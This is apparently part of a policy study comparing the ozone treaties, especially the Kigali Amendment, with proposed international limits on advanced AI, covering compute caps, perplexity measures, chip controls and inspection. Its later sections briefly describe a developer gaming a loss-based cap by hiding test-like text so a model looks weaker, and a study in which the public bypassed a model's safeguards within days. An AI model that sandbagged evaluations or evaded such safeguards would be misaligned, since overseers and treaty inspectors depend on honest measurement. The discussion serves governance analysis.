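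His test can be extended to HFCs. Suppose a tonne of CO2-equivalent does $50 of harm worldwide and one country suffers a fiftieth of it, or $1. That country gains from any cut that costs it less than $1 a tonne, even if it acts alone. Before Kigali, TEAP estimated that converting factories in developing countries would cost between 5 and 54 cents a tonne, depending on the plan. The estimates left out several other costs, including the disposal of old equipment, but they suggest that for large countries, the benefits of many cuts came close to covering the cost. Several governments have cut HFCs by more than the treaty requires. Canada had cut its HFCs by 25 per cent by 2022, when its limit required only 10.

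### Where the low cost came from

If the treaty itself made cuts cheap, low cost can't separately explain why states accepted it. Dugoua tested for this effect with CFCs. She counted the scientific articles and American patents that mentioned any of the fourteen molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. As a comparison group, she used hazardous air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes, and the number was not growing. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weighted the comparison molecules to match the substitutes' earlier history more closely, gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

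These results are evidence against the common claim that companies already had substitutes and were waiting for a treaty to create a market. If they had, patents should have jumped in 1987 and 1988 as companies rushed to protect their finished inventions. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Many of the molecules had been known on paper for decades, but engineers still had to learn how toxic they were and how to make refrigerators that worked with them.

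The timing leaves room for another cause, because after the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988, companies could expect much stricter rules than those of 1987. Dugoua's method cannot easily separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of the phase-out companies expected. Pressure from shoppers is an unlikely explanation, since she found that patents rose just as much for substitutes that consumers never encounter. Regulation, or the prospect of it, therefore seems to have lowered the cost.

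This helps to reconcile two views of the Protocol. Economic theory, including Barrett's early work, predicts that countries will sign treaties only when the cuts cost them little. Dugoua accepts that the first step was modest, but argues that it made the next one cheaper. Suppose governments will pay up to $10 a tonne, and the first half of the cuts costs $5 a tonne and the second half $30. They will agree only to the first half. If that agreement leads companies to invest in research that cuts the cost of the second half to $8, governments can later accept a complete phase-out.

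Low cost was an important reason states agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016, but earlier regulation had helped to lower that cost. A 2006 European rule on car air conditioners led DuPont and Honeywell to develop the substitute gas HFO-1234yf, and by 2016 negotiators could assume that such gases would become cheaper.

### Companies and expert panels

Chemical companies decided which substitutes to develop, which gave them what *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) calls "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on manufacturers to tell them what was feasible. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the work in 1986, before the treaty existed, and its yearly spending passed $45 million in 1989.

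Falkner's best evidence comes from the years after 1987. DuPont invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while its British rival ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to certain HCFCs, and the United States was more cautious. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Americans had pushed for strict controls on CFCs and the Europeans had resisted. American and European companies had different products to sell, though scientists in the two regions had not reached different conclusions.

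According to the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, the United States tends to press other countries to adopt an environmental rule when both environmentalists and regulated companies want it, since companies that already bear the cost at home want their foreign competitors to bear it too. The 2022 Senate debate closely fits this pattern. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, likewise argue that international rules offered DuPont more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable, but they also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. DuPont had known about substitutes for years without asking for limits, so commercial interest alone cannot explain why it changed its mind in 1986.

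A statistical study of many treaties gives less support to this account. Scarpa and colleagues, in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, found that lobbying by environmental groups made countries more likely to take part, while industrial lobbying had no significant effect. The characteristics of the agreement mattered most. This partly supports Barrett, but an average over many treaties may hide opposite effects of industrial lobbying. Industry opposes most environmental rules, and the main producers of a harmful substance rarely expect to profit from its replacement.

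In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that the penalties and the companies' profits both get too much credit for the treaty's success. In 1987 nobody knew how to replace CFCs in every use, so governments could not have calculated the costs or negotiated a complete agreement. Instead, they set a direction and asked committees of engineers, many from the companies concerned, to solve the problem one industry at a time. The threat of a ban gave companies a reason to share what they knew, and exemptions protected those that had tried in good faith to replace CFCs and failed. On this view, the treaty worked because the parties revised their targets as they learned more.

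This explains the steady tightening of the ozone rules better than a one-off calculation of costs and benefits does, but it explains less about why states submit to the process at all. Engineers could have taught governments a lot about HFCs between 2009 and 2014, yet India and others still refused to open negotiations.

### Scientific agreement and public alarm

Peter Haas, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials was decisive. Its members shared an understanding of the danger, held posts in the EPA and the UN Environment Programme, and persuaded governments to act before the danger was proven. Benedick, who led the American delegation, also gave science a major role, along with an informed public and American leadership.

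The American public responded strongly to the first warnings about CFCs in 1974, and consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein thinks this was possible because skin cancer is easy to imagine and giving up spray cans is no great hardship. The public in most European countries was relatively indifferent. European governments had the same research and the same pictures of the ozone hole, but in 1987 they offered a freeze, while the Americans proposed cuts of 95 per cent. The 50 per cent cut in the treaty was a compromise.

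On climate change the positions reversed, with European governments supporting binding limits and the United States opposing them. A fixed national attitude to science or the environment can't explain both cases. Alarm seems to have affected policy most where controls were cheap for the country's own companies, so it is hard to treat alarm as an independent cause. It could still have been a necessary one, because without the fear of skin cancer, Congress might never have passed the laws that led DuPont to look for substitutes.

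### The same gases under two treaties

HFCs have been covered by two treaties, which allows a comparison of treaty design. Under Kyoto, they were part of a national greenhouse gas total that only developed countries had to limit. Under the Montreal Protocol, they have their own limits, and developing countries have accepted those limits too. But the two agreements were made nineteen years apart. In 1997 there was no HFO to replace HFCs in cars, and Chinese factories had much less reason to expect limits on their HFC business in their main export markets. Developing countries may therefore have accepted limits because of the treaty's design or because substitutes had become available.

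HFC-23 is a better test because the method of destroying it hardly changed. Factories could already burn the gas in the 1990s, and Wara later put the cost at about 25 euro cents per tonne of CO2-equivalent. If low cost had been enough, developing countries would have ordered their factories to destroy the gas long before Kigali, or accepted a duty to do so under the climate treaty. They did neither, and Kyoto's carbon credits gave them a reason to wait. The Kigali Amendment made destruction compulsory and allowed the Fund to pay for it.

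So the choice of treaty mattered even when the cut was very cheap. But that evidence only covers what states promised. Air measurements suggest that about 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions a year are still unexplained, so states may not comply with a well-designed treaty even when the cut is cheap.

In 2014 the Montreal Protocol already had its trade rules, its Fund, its expert panels and nearly universal membership, but opponents still blocked talks on HFCs. They agreed to limits in Kigali two years later, although the institution had not changed and the harm had not become more visible. By then, substitutes had improved, developed countries had offered better financial terms, and India had proposed its own amendment. The institution made agreement possible, but these changes better explain why it came when it did.

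### Methyl bromide, where substitutes were poor

Methyl bromide allows the reverse comparison, of a different substance under the same treaty. Growers inject this gas into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes to kill weeds, fungi and worms. It also destroys ozone, and the treaty required developed countries to stop using it by 2005, except for some uses such as treating goods in quarantine.

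A country could ask for a "critical use" exemption for methyl bromide if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market. A committee of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) evaluated each request, and the parties decided. Growers argued that alternatives that worked in one region would fail in another with different soil or weather. The first exemptions were very large.

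| Year of use | Exemptions for developed countries |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Over 12,500 tonnes agreed in March 2004, with more added later that year |
| 2006 | Over 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 tonnes provisionally |
| 2025 | 2.85 tonnes, for Canadian strawberry plants |

The early figures come from Down To Earth, and the last figure comes from UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*. Down To Earth reported in December 2004 that developed countries had won the extensions by arguing that they had no economically viable substitute. Canada promised not to ask for an exemption for 2026, according to the copy of the decision on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties.

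Methyl bromide was subject to the same kind of trade rules as CFCs, and its phase-out was supported by the same Fund and motivated by the same fear of ozone loss. Rich countries still did not accept the planned date when the cost to their farmers was high. This is strong evidence that cost limits what states will accept, even under a well-designed treaty. It is also a reason for caution in applying the ozone treaty's record to harder problems, because its parties met their deadlines most easily where industry had substitutes to sell.

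But the exemptions shrank by more than 99.9 per cent over twenty years. Governments had to justify each request to experts who knew which methods had worked elsewhere. The parties noted in the 2025 decision that combining chemical and non-chemical methods gave excellent results. This history fits Sabel and Victor's account well. The parties set a date, let growers show where meeting it was impracticable, and kept reviewing the exceptions. Without exemptions, the treaty might have lost the United States, the largest user.

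Methyl bromide differed from CFCs in more than cost. Its makers had no single new product to sell in its place, and growers, who had to change their methods, were numerous and politically well connected. The phase-out may therefore have been delayed because producers had less to gain from it, as well as because the substitutes were poor.

### Methane, plastics and shipping

Three negotiations outside the ozone treaty lacked different parts of its combination of advantages.

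In November 2021 the United States and the European Union launched the Global Methane Pledge, whose members promise to help cut the world's methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. More than 150 countries have joined, but China, India and Russia had not by the end of 2025. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, and some cuts cost little or nothing, because an oil company that repairs a leaking pipe can sell the gas it saves. Yet the pledge is voluntary, sets no targets for individual countries and has no penalty for missing the collective target. Methane also comes from millions of cattle, rice fields, rubbish dumps, wells and mines, so governments cannot control it by limiting the output of a few factories.

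Plastic pollution is visible on beaches and in rivers worldwide. In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on it by the end of 2024. They missed that deadline at talks in South Korea, and another round in Geneva ended without agreement in August 2025. Around a hundred countries wanted to limit production. Oil-producing states, which supply the raw material, wanted the treaty to focus on waste, and they could block production limits because the talks worked by consensus. Paper or glass can replace some packaging cheaply, but plastic has thousands of other uses, and few of its makers expect to profit from replacing it.

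Shipping already had an international regulator, the International Maritime Organization (IMO). This UN agency has made binding rules for decades, and port inspectors can detain a ship that breaks them, whatever flag it flies. In April 2025 a large majority of governments there approved a plan to charge large ships for emissions above set levels and put the money into a fund. They met in October to adopt it, but the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

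Treaty design does not easily explain the shipping case, because the plan had both a penalty and a fund and still was not agreed. The plan was also expensive, since clean fuels cost far more than oil, and its strongest opponent was the United States, the world's largest economy. Trade penalties favour whichever side has more market power and is willing to use it. The threat of them had helped to bring countries into the ozone treaty, but in this case the United States used trade threats to stop an agreement.

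### Comparing the cases

The table shows the situation at the end of 2025. "Few producers" means governments could control most of the harm through a small number of companies.

| Case | Visible harm | Affordable substitutes | Trade penalty | Fund | Few producers | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987–1990 | Partly, then clearly | Partly, improving | Yes | From 1990 | Yes | Yes |
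| Methyl bromide | Yes | Poor for some crops | Yes | Yes | Few makers, many growers | Yes, with large exemptions |
| HFCs under Kyoto, 1997 | No | Some, including HFC-23 destruction | No | Carbon credits only | Yes | Only within rich countries' totals |
| HFCs in Kigali, 2016 | No | For many uses, improving | From 2033 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methane pledge, 2021 | No | For oil and gas, less so for farming | No | No dedicated fund | No | No |
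| Plastics talks, 2025 | Yes | For some uses | None agreed | None agreed | No | No |
| Shipping plan, 2025 | No | No | Ships detained in port | Proposed | No | Postponed |

A few cases can refute simple explanations of why states accept binding cuts. Visible harm does not guarantee a binding agreement, as the failed plastics talks show, and Kigali succeeded without it. Low cost is not enough on its own, as methane and HFC-23 under Kyoto show. An experienced institution with a way to enforce its rules may still fail, as the IMO did in 2025.

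We cannot tell from the table how much each condition contributed. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seven cases, several of which fall somewhere between yes and no. The full successes all come from one treaty, so anything peculiar to that treaty, such as its expert panels or its habit of consensus, would fit the pattern equally well. Having few producers matches the results about as closely as having both a penalty and a fund. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* notes that governments have struggled to repeat the ozone treaty's design elsewhere, and suggests it may have been a "fluke case".

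The results also depend on the year of the comparison. A table drawn up in 2014 would have listed the HFC proposals as a failure after five years of trying. The plastics and shipping talks may likewise succeed later, perhaps in a weaker form.

### Did Kigali borrow its force from the ozone hole?

Kigali seems to show that states will accept binding limits without visible harm if the treaty is well designed and the cuts are cheap. A critic can answer that Kigali relied on an earlier harm that was visible and better understood, the ozone hole. Governments created the Fund, agreed to end CFCs and brought in China and India in the years after scientists had linked the hole to CFCs. By 2016 every government was already a member, and none had to be persuaded that such a treaty should exist. Delegates extended the trade ban to HFCs in a single night with little debate. HFCs were also in use largely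 because of the Protocol, so its parties had a special responsibility for them that they did not have for methane or coal. On this view, Kigali is weak evidence of what governments would do if they had to start from nothing.

The history supports much of this. For nearly two decades, HFCs fell under a climate treaty that had no comparable institution and never set a separate limit on them. Negotiators outside the ozone treaty have had to argue about money, voting and enforcement as well as the cuts themselves, as they did in the plastics talks.

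Alarm about the ozone hole explains less of the original treaty than the critic supposes. Governments wrote the trade ban and the limit on consumption into the 1987 text before scientists had established what caused the hole. American producers' interests and the favourable cost-benefit analysis were already influencing policy. Alarm is a more plausible explanation for the phase-out and the Fund, which came after the evidence of 1988.

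The existing ozone treaty also did not commit any government to cut HFCs, and a government could have stayed in it while refusing the amendment. Opponents used the treaty's procedures to delay talks for years. They dropped their opposition after winning later deadlines, money and a free choice of technology, none of which depended on fear of skin cancer.

Shipping offers another test of whether alarm over one harm is enough to secure later limits on another. Governments strengthened the IMO's pollution rules after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spread oil along the English and French coasts. The IMO, like the ozone treaty, therefore owed much to a visible harm. Its climate plan still stalled in 2025, when it faced high costs and a powerful opponent.

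The reply shows that an inherited institution is not sufficient, but not that governments could have managed without one. In none of the cases here did governments create a binding worldwide limit from scratch, with enforcement and funding, against a harm that was still mostly a forecast. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest, though its negotiators had already seen a picture of the ozone hole.

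## The ozone treaty as a precedent for limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

### What AI proposals take from the ozone treaty

People who now propose international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) fear most that a company or a state will build a superintelligence, a system better than people at every intellectual task, and lose control of it. No such system exists yet, and they have nothing like the picture of the ozone hole to show governments. So they look for treaties in which states accepted limits in advance, and some have turned to the ozone treaty.

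Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, writing that it had moved the world from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". HFCs were safer only for the ozone layer, and the proposal does not mention that governments had agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them. Governments agreed on the first cuts under the ozone treaty before anyone had established the cause of the ozone hole, but the proposal puts the discovery first. The actual order would have suited the proposal better, since it calls for governments to act before there is proof of harm.

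The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing used to train AI, registers the chips and bans some research. The paper cites the Montreal Protocol on a narrow point, that Congress amended the Clean Air Act to bind American companies after the United States ratified the protocol. As precedents for its proposal to stop selling chips to non-members, the paper cites Cold War export controls and treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, even though the ozone treaty also banned some trade with non-members.

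Finke (2026) draws more on the ozone agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which is about how limits on AI should end. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed on research first and left cuts for later. Finke's AI agreement would reverse that order, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did. Limits would begin at once, and a new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for relaxing them. Finke adds that no state has ever left either ozone treaty. This paper also doesn't discuss Kigali.

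Yet Kigali is in some ways the closer parallel. Its parties limited a useful product because of harm that was mostly predicted rather than observed, using a trade ban, a fund and the promise of substitutes. How well each of these measures could work for AI is a separate question.

### Chips, copied models and rented computing

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which are physical goods from very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to print the finest circuits. HFCs are much easier to make, so a ban on selling chips to countries outside an AI treaty would be harder to evade than Kigali's ban on selling HFCs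 to non-members.

The institute's draft would apply such a ban from the start, whereas Kigali's begins in 2033. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but could sell them to non-members only if the treaty's technical body authorised it. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a member, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

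A trained model's weights are a file, and whoever has the file can copy it without going back to the supplier. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than the draft would allow, and had published the weights of many of them. They concede that no treaty could stop people from using these models, though it could prevent large amounts of further training. Old refrigerators full of CFCs posed a similar problem, but a refrigerator can leak its gas only once, while people can keep copying a model.

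A country can also rent time on chips over the internet instead of owning them. The draft allows this, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching the rented chips, but suggests that members could forbid it if necessary. Kigali has a similar gap, since non-parties will still be able to buy finished air conditioners after 2033.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A government can evidently extend a trade control from goods to services if it controls the goods that the services depend on.

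The American rule nevertheless works differently from the ozone treaty's bans. A country could escape those bans by joining the treaty, or by complying without joining. A Chinese company can't escape the licence requirement by accepting limits on its AI, and the rule does not limit what American companies train. The rule may slow China, but it gives China no reason to accept a treaty. It also gives China another reason to develop its own chip industry, which would make a later threat to withhold chips less effective.

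Barrett thought the threat to restrict trade in CFCs was credible because members would otherwise have lost business to outsiders. Members of an AI treaty would lose sales by enforcing a ban on selling chips to outsiders, so they would have reason to enforce it only if they believed an outsider's AI endangered them.

### What could compensate a state for holding back

The costs the Multilateral Fund covers are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits a state gives up by holding back from advanced AI are much harder to price. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a treaty would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Suppose a government with an economy of $2 trillion thinks that AI above the limit would add one percentage point of growth a year. After five years, holding back would cost it about $100 billion a year, more than 140 times the Fund's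 entire budget for 2027–2029.

Most countries could not build the most advanced systems, so they would give up far less than the few that could. They might join for a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the international laboratory start with scientific problems such as new medical treatments and share the results among members at almost no extra cost per country. The institute's draft would let only members own and run chips, under supervision. As reasons to join, these benefits have one advantage over a protected ozone layer, which is that members can withhold them from outsiders. But the new medicines do not exist yet, and developing countries may want more than a promise of them, since those that negotiated in London in 1990 insisted on a fund.

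A fund for AI could also pay costs that are easy to measure, such as moving chips into monitored buildings, hosting inspectors and employing researchers whose work the treaty had banned. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for employing researchers, a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. None of this would persuade the United States or China, which have the most to give up. American senators objected even to the modest sums that Chinese companies might receive through the Multilateral Fund.

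The holdouts in Kigali agreed largely because they got more time, and that concession would be dangerous in an AI treaty. The extra HFCs that India's group uses before its freeze will add slightly to warming, but a state with four extra years to develop AI might complete the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

Kigali's baselines also left the largest users with the largest allowances. Most proposals for AI set one ceiling for everyone, so the leading country would have to stop at the ceiling while its rivals caught up. It could demand a higher ceiling for itself, but then its rivals would have little reason to sign.

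### Does AI have substitutes?

People who buy refrigerators want cold food and don't care which gas cools it. Some AI buyers are similar. A hospital that wants help reading scans can use a program that does nothing else, and the institute's draft leaves research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and new materials unrestricted. But an army that wants to out-plan its enemies, or a company that wants to automate its research, is buying general intelligence, which is also the dangerous part of the product.

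Hausenloy and colleagues hope for safer designs whose limits engineers would understand in advance. They acknowledge that such designs would carry a "safety tax" (they would be less capable or more expensive) and that customers in a competitive market would choose unsafe ones instead. Substitutes for CFCs had the same disadvantage in 1987, and Dugoua's patent counts suggest that controls gave companies a reason to improve them. A firm limit on today's methods might likewise draw money and talent into safer AI, and so lower the cost of stricter limits later.

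There are two reasons to doubt that it would go as well. Chemists in 1987 had a list of promising molecules, while nobody knows whether a safe AI design could match the abilities of an unsafe one. Research on AI substitutes could also backfire, whereas no discovery about HFCs could have made CFCs more harmful. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models more powerful if it became public.

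The companies' interests differ too. DuPont had a new gas to sell when limits on the old one arrived, but AI companies have no such replacement. Even so, Finke reports that the heads of two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A company that supports a cap but has no replacement to sell may change its mind when the cap starts to cost it money.

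Limits would be cheaper if they covered only abilities that customers don't want. People who use AI to write software rarely need instructions for making a pathogen, so a developer could block such answers and lose few sales. Such a limit resembles the duty to destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product, more than the cuts in HFCs that people buy. Blocking every such answer is hard, however. Finke describes a 2025 study in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days.

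### Measuring what a treaty limits

A limit also needs a unit. The Kigali Amendment uses global warming potential (GWP) to compare gases, and an AI treaty would need a similar measure to compare models. The two main candidates are the amount of computing used in training and a statistic called perplexity.

Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing because governments can measure it before a model exists, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

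A tonne of HFC-134a will cause about as much warming in 2045 as it did in 2016, but a given amount of computing does not keep its meaning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for any given level of ability to a third every year. To keep ability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit at the same rate:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² after four years.

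By then the limit would be close to the level that the draft now leaves unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. This is why the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, whereas the ozone treaty never had to ban research in chemistry.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Suppose it gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another. The geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

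In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the company's perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, according to the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which called perplexity a good candidate for one of the measurements.

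On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out the wider plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the limits would rise as safeguards improved. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, objected that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point if each company decides for itself when safeguards are good enough, but he goes too far if an outside body decides.

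Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of limiting loss. According to the paper, loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game. For example, a company could leave out of pretraining the kind of text that inspectors use for the test, so that its model appeared weaker than it was. Finally, a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, and whose effects the loss does not register.

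The first and third drawbacks can be roughly quantified. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models with published weights on an index that combines many tests of ability. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best published models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models under a cap on perplexity would still gain about 5. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' unpublished models. It may also not hold once a cap is in force, because companies would put more effort into every kind of improvement the cap did not cover.

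| | CO2-equivalent (Kigali) | Computing (the institute's draft) | Perplexity (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Warming from a quantity of gas | Arithmetic used in training | How well a model predicts text after pretraining |
| What it misses | Unlisted gases, and gas in imported products | Better methods of training | Reinforcement learning |
| Does one unit do the same harm ten years later? | Very nearly | No, more | Probably more |
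| How the limit moves | Down, on fixed dates | Changed by a technical body | Up, as safeguards improve |

GWP is also imperfect, but companies usually get around a limit based on it by doing something useful. A manufacturer that wants to sell more air conditioners within its quota switches to a gas that warms less, which reduces the harm the treaty addresses. A developer that wants a stronger model within a perplexity cap switches to reinforcement learning and gets the stronger model, which can bring back the harm the cap is meant to prevent.

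The direction of the limits also affects investment. Kigali lowers its limits on known dates, so a company that makes substitutes can expect a growing market. AI developers who expect a limit to rise have reason to prepare for the increase. Finke worries that they would spend the last years of a fixed-term treaty getting ready to resume at full speed.

### Checking compliance without an atmosphere

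Scientists could detect unreported HFC-23 because every factory's waste gas ends up in the same air. Training an AI model leaves no such trace for stations in other countries to sample, so nobody can compare all the training that governments declare with an independent world total.

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find one with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their draft would require members to declare every cluster of more than 16. Governments would have to rely on sales records, police work and informers to find the small ones. Europe's experience with HFC smuggling is not encouraging, and chips worth about $31,000 each are easier to hide than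 cylinders of gas.

Under the proposed AI treaty, inspectors would do much of what atmospheric measurements do for the ozone treaty, which is to detect violations. American and Chinese officials would have to approve every medium-sized training run on site, and the AI treaty's council could send a team to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so one check is to allow only slow cables. The owner could then use the chips to answer customers' questions but couldn't easily train a new model on them. Chips that outsiders could monitor reliably from a distance might take two to five years to develop.

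These measures are far more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty. They would also identify which site is breaking the rules, something air samples can seldom do. But they work only where inspectors know to look. The draft also bans certain research, and a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers could escape notice.

AI progress since the draft appeared has made inspection even harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that AI models could not yet contribute much to building their successors, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about what finished models were doing. A year later, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its Claude models were leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.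 The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, a treaty would now have to control how companies use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a company that wanted to hide something could decline to invite evaluators.

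### Rivalry, speed and the missing treaty

Rivalry over refrigerants was commercial, and no government thought its survival depended on HFC-134a. Many governments see AI as a source of military power, and Altman and Brockman themselves describe a growing national stake in having the most capable systems. The leading countries are also close in AI capability. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke cites an average American lead of seven months. Both governments would need to discover a violation sooner than scientists discovered the new CFC-11, about six years after emissions began to rise.

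If countries that use 2 per cent of the world's HFCs stay outside Kigali, the others still get most of the benefit. But on the view that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, one outsider could cancel the whole benefit of an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore go beyond trade penalties. Their draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres in a country that was developing superintelligence, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Such a threat might deter a small state, but it is hard to believe against the United States or China, because the countries carrying it out would suffer too, as Barrett argued about severe trade penalties.

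Treaties are also slow. The Kigali Amendment came seven years after the first proposal on HFCs, and most developing countries had another seven before their freeze. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of about 2,200 in seven years. Finke proposes imposing limits first and negotiating the rest later, but governments would have to accept the most expensive part of the bargain at the start. The ozone treaty instead began with modest cuts, which made later ones cheaper.

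Even that pace depended on having a treaty to amend, and no universal treaty on AI exists. The drafters of a new one would have to settle who can outvote whom, as the ozone treaty's parties had done long before Kigali. The institute's draft gives the United States and China a veto each and lets their council amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. That may be realistic about who develops AI, but it would be hard to persuade India or Brazil to accept it.

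Building on an old treaty also deters states from leaving, since a state can apparently get out of Kigali only by giving up the whole Montreal Protocol. A new AI treaty has no older benefits for a departing state to lose, so its drafters have to create another deterrent. Scher and colleagues would require a state to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because builders have completed an advanced data centre in about that time, and members would need to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Finke also expects governments to break a treaty that they can't leave. Both positions are reasonable, but drafters can't follow both, because an easy exit would attract more members and bind them less.

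### Could good design bind states before a disaster?

To illustrate what a treaty would have to do, suppose two rival states could each build a superintelligence. A state that builds one gains an advantage worth 5, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Both governments believe that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state builds one and 12 per cent if both do.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
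|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 12 = −7 |

Each state does best by doing what the other does. Neither would want to build alone, so a treaty mainly has to assure each that the other is holding back. Now suppose they believe the risks are 4 and 6 per cent. A state that builds alone gains 1. If the other state builds, it loses 1 by building too and 4 by holding back. Each state then does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

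A penalty can change this second case. If a state that builds alone loses access to chips worth 3 to it, it ends up with −2 and does better to hold back. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the others have only a one in four chance of detecting the project, the expected penalty is 0.75, and the state still does better to build.

Supporters of a treaty can take some encouragement from this. The states' choices depend on how large they believe the risk to be, and they can come to believe it is large without a disaster. Governments agreed to halve CFCs based on a theory and some disputed measurements, and to cut HFCs based on projections. Many leading figures in AI, in China as well as the United States, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because chip-making is so concentrated, a coalition of a few countries would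 also have more power over outsiders than the ozone treaty's members ever had over HFCs. Scher and colleagues add the example of a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which was meant to stop such weapons before armies used them.

Sceptics can answer that the states gave up little in all these cases, because soldiers had other weapons and buyers of air conditioners had other gases. Where substitutes were poor, as with methyl bromide, rich countries insisted on large exemptions. The obvious exemption from an AI treaty would be for national security, and that exemption alone might be enough to defeat the treaty. Finke attributes states' acceptance of nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and states formed that belief after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the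 agreement they propose does not exist.

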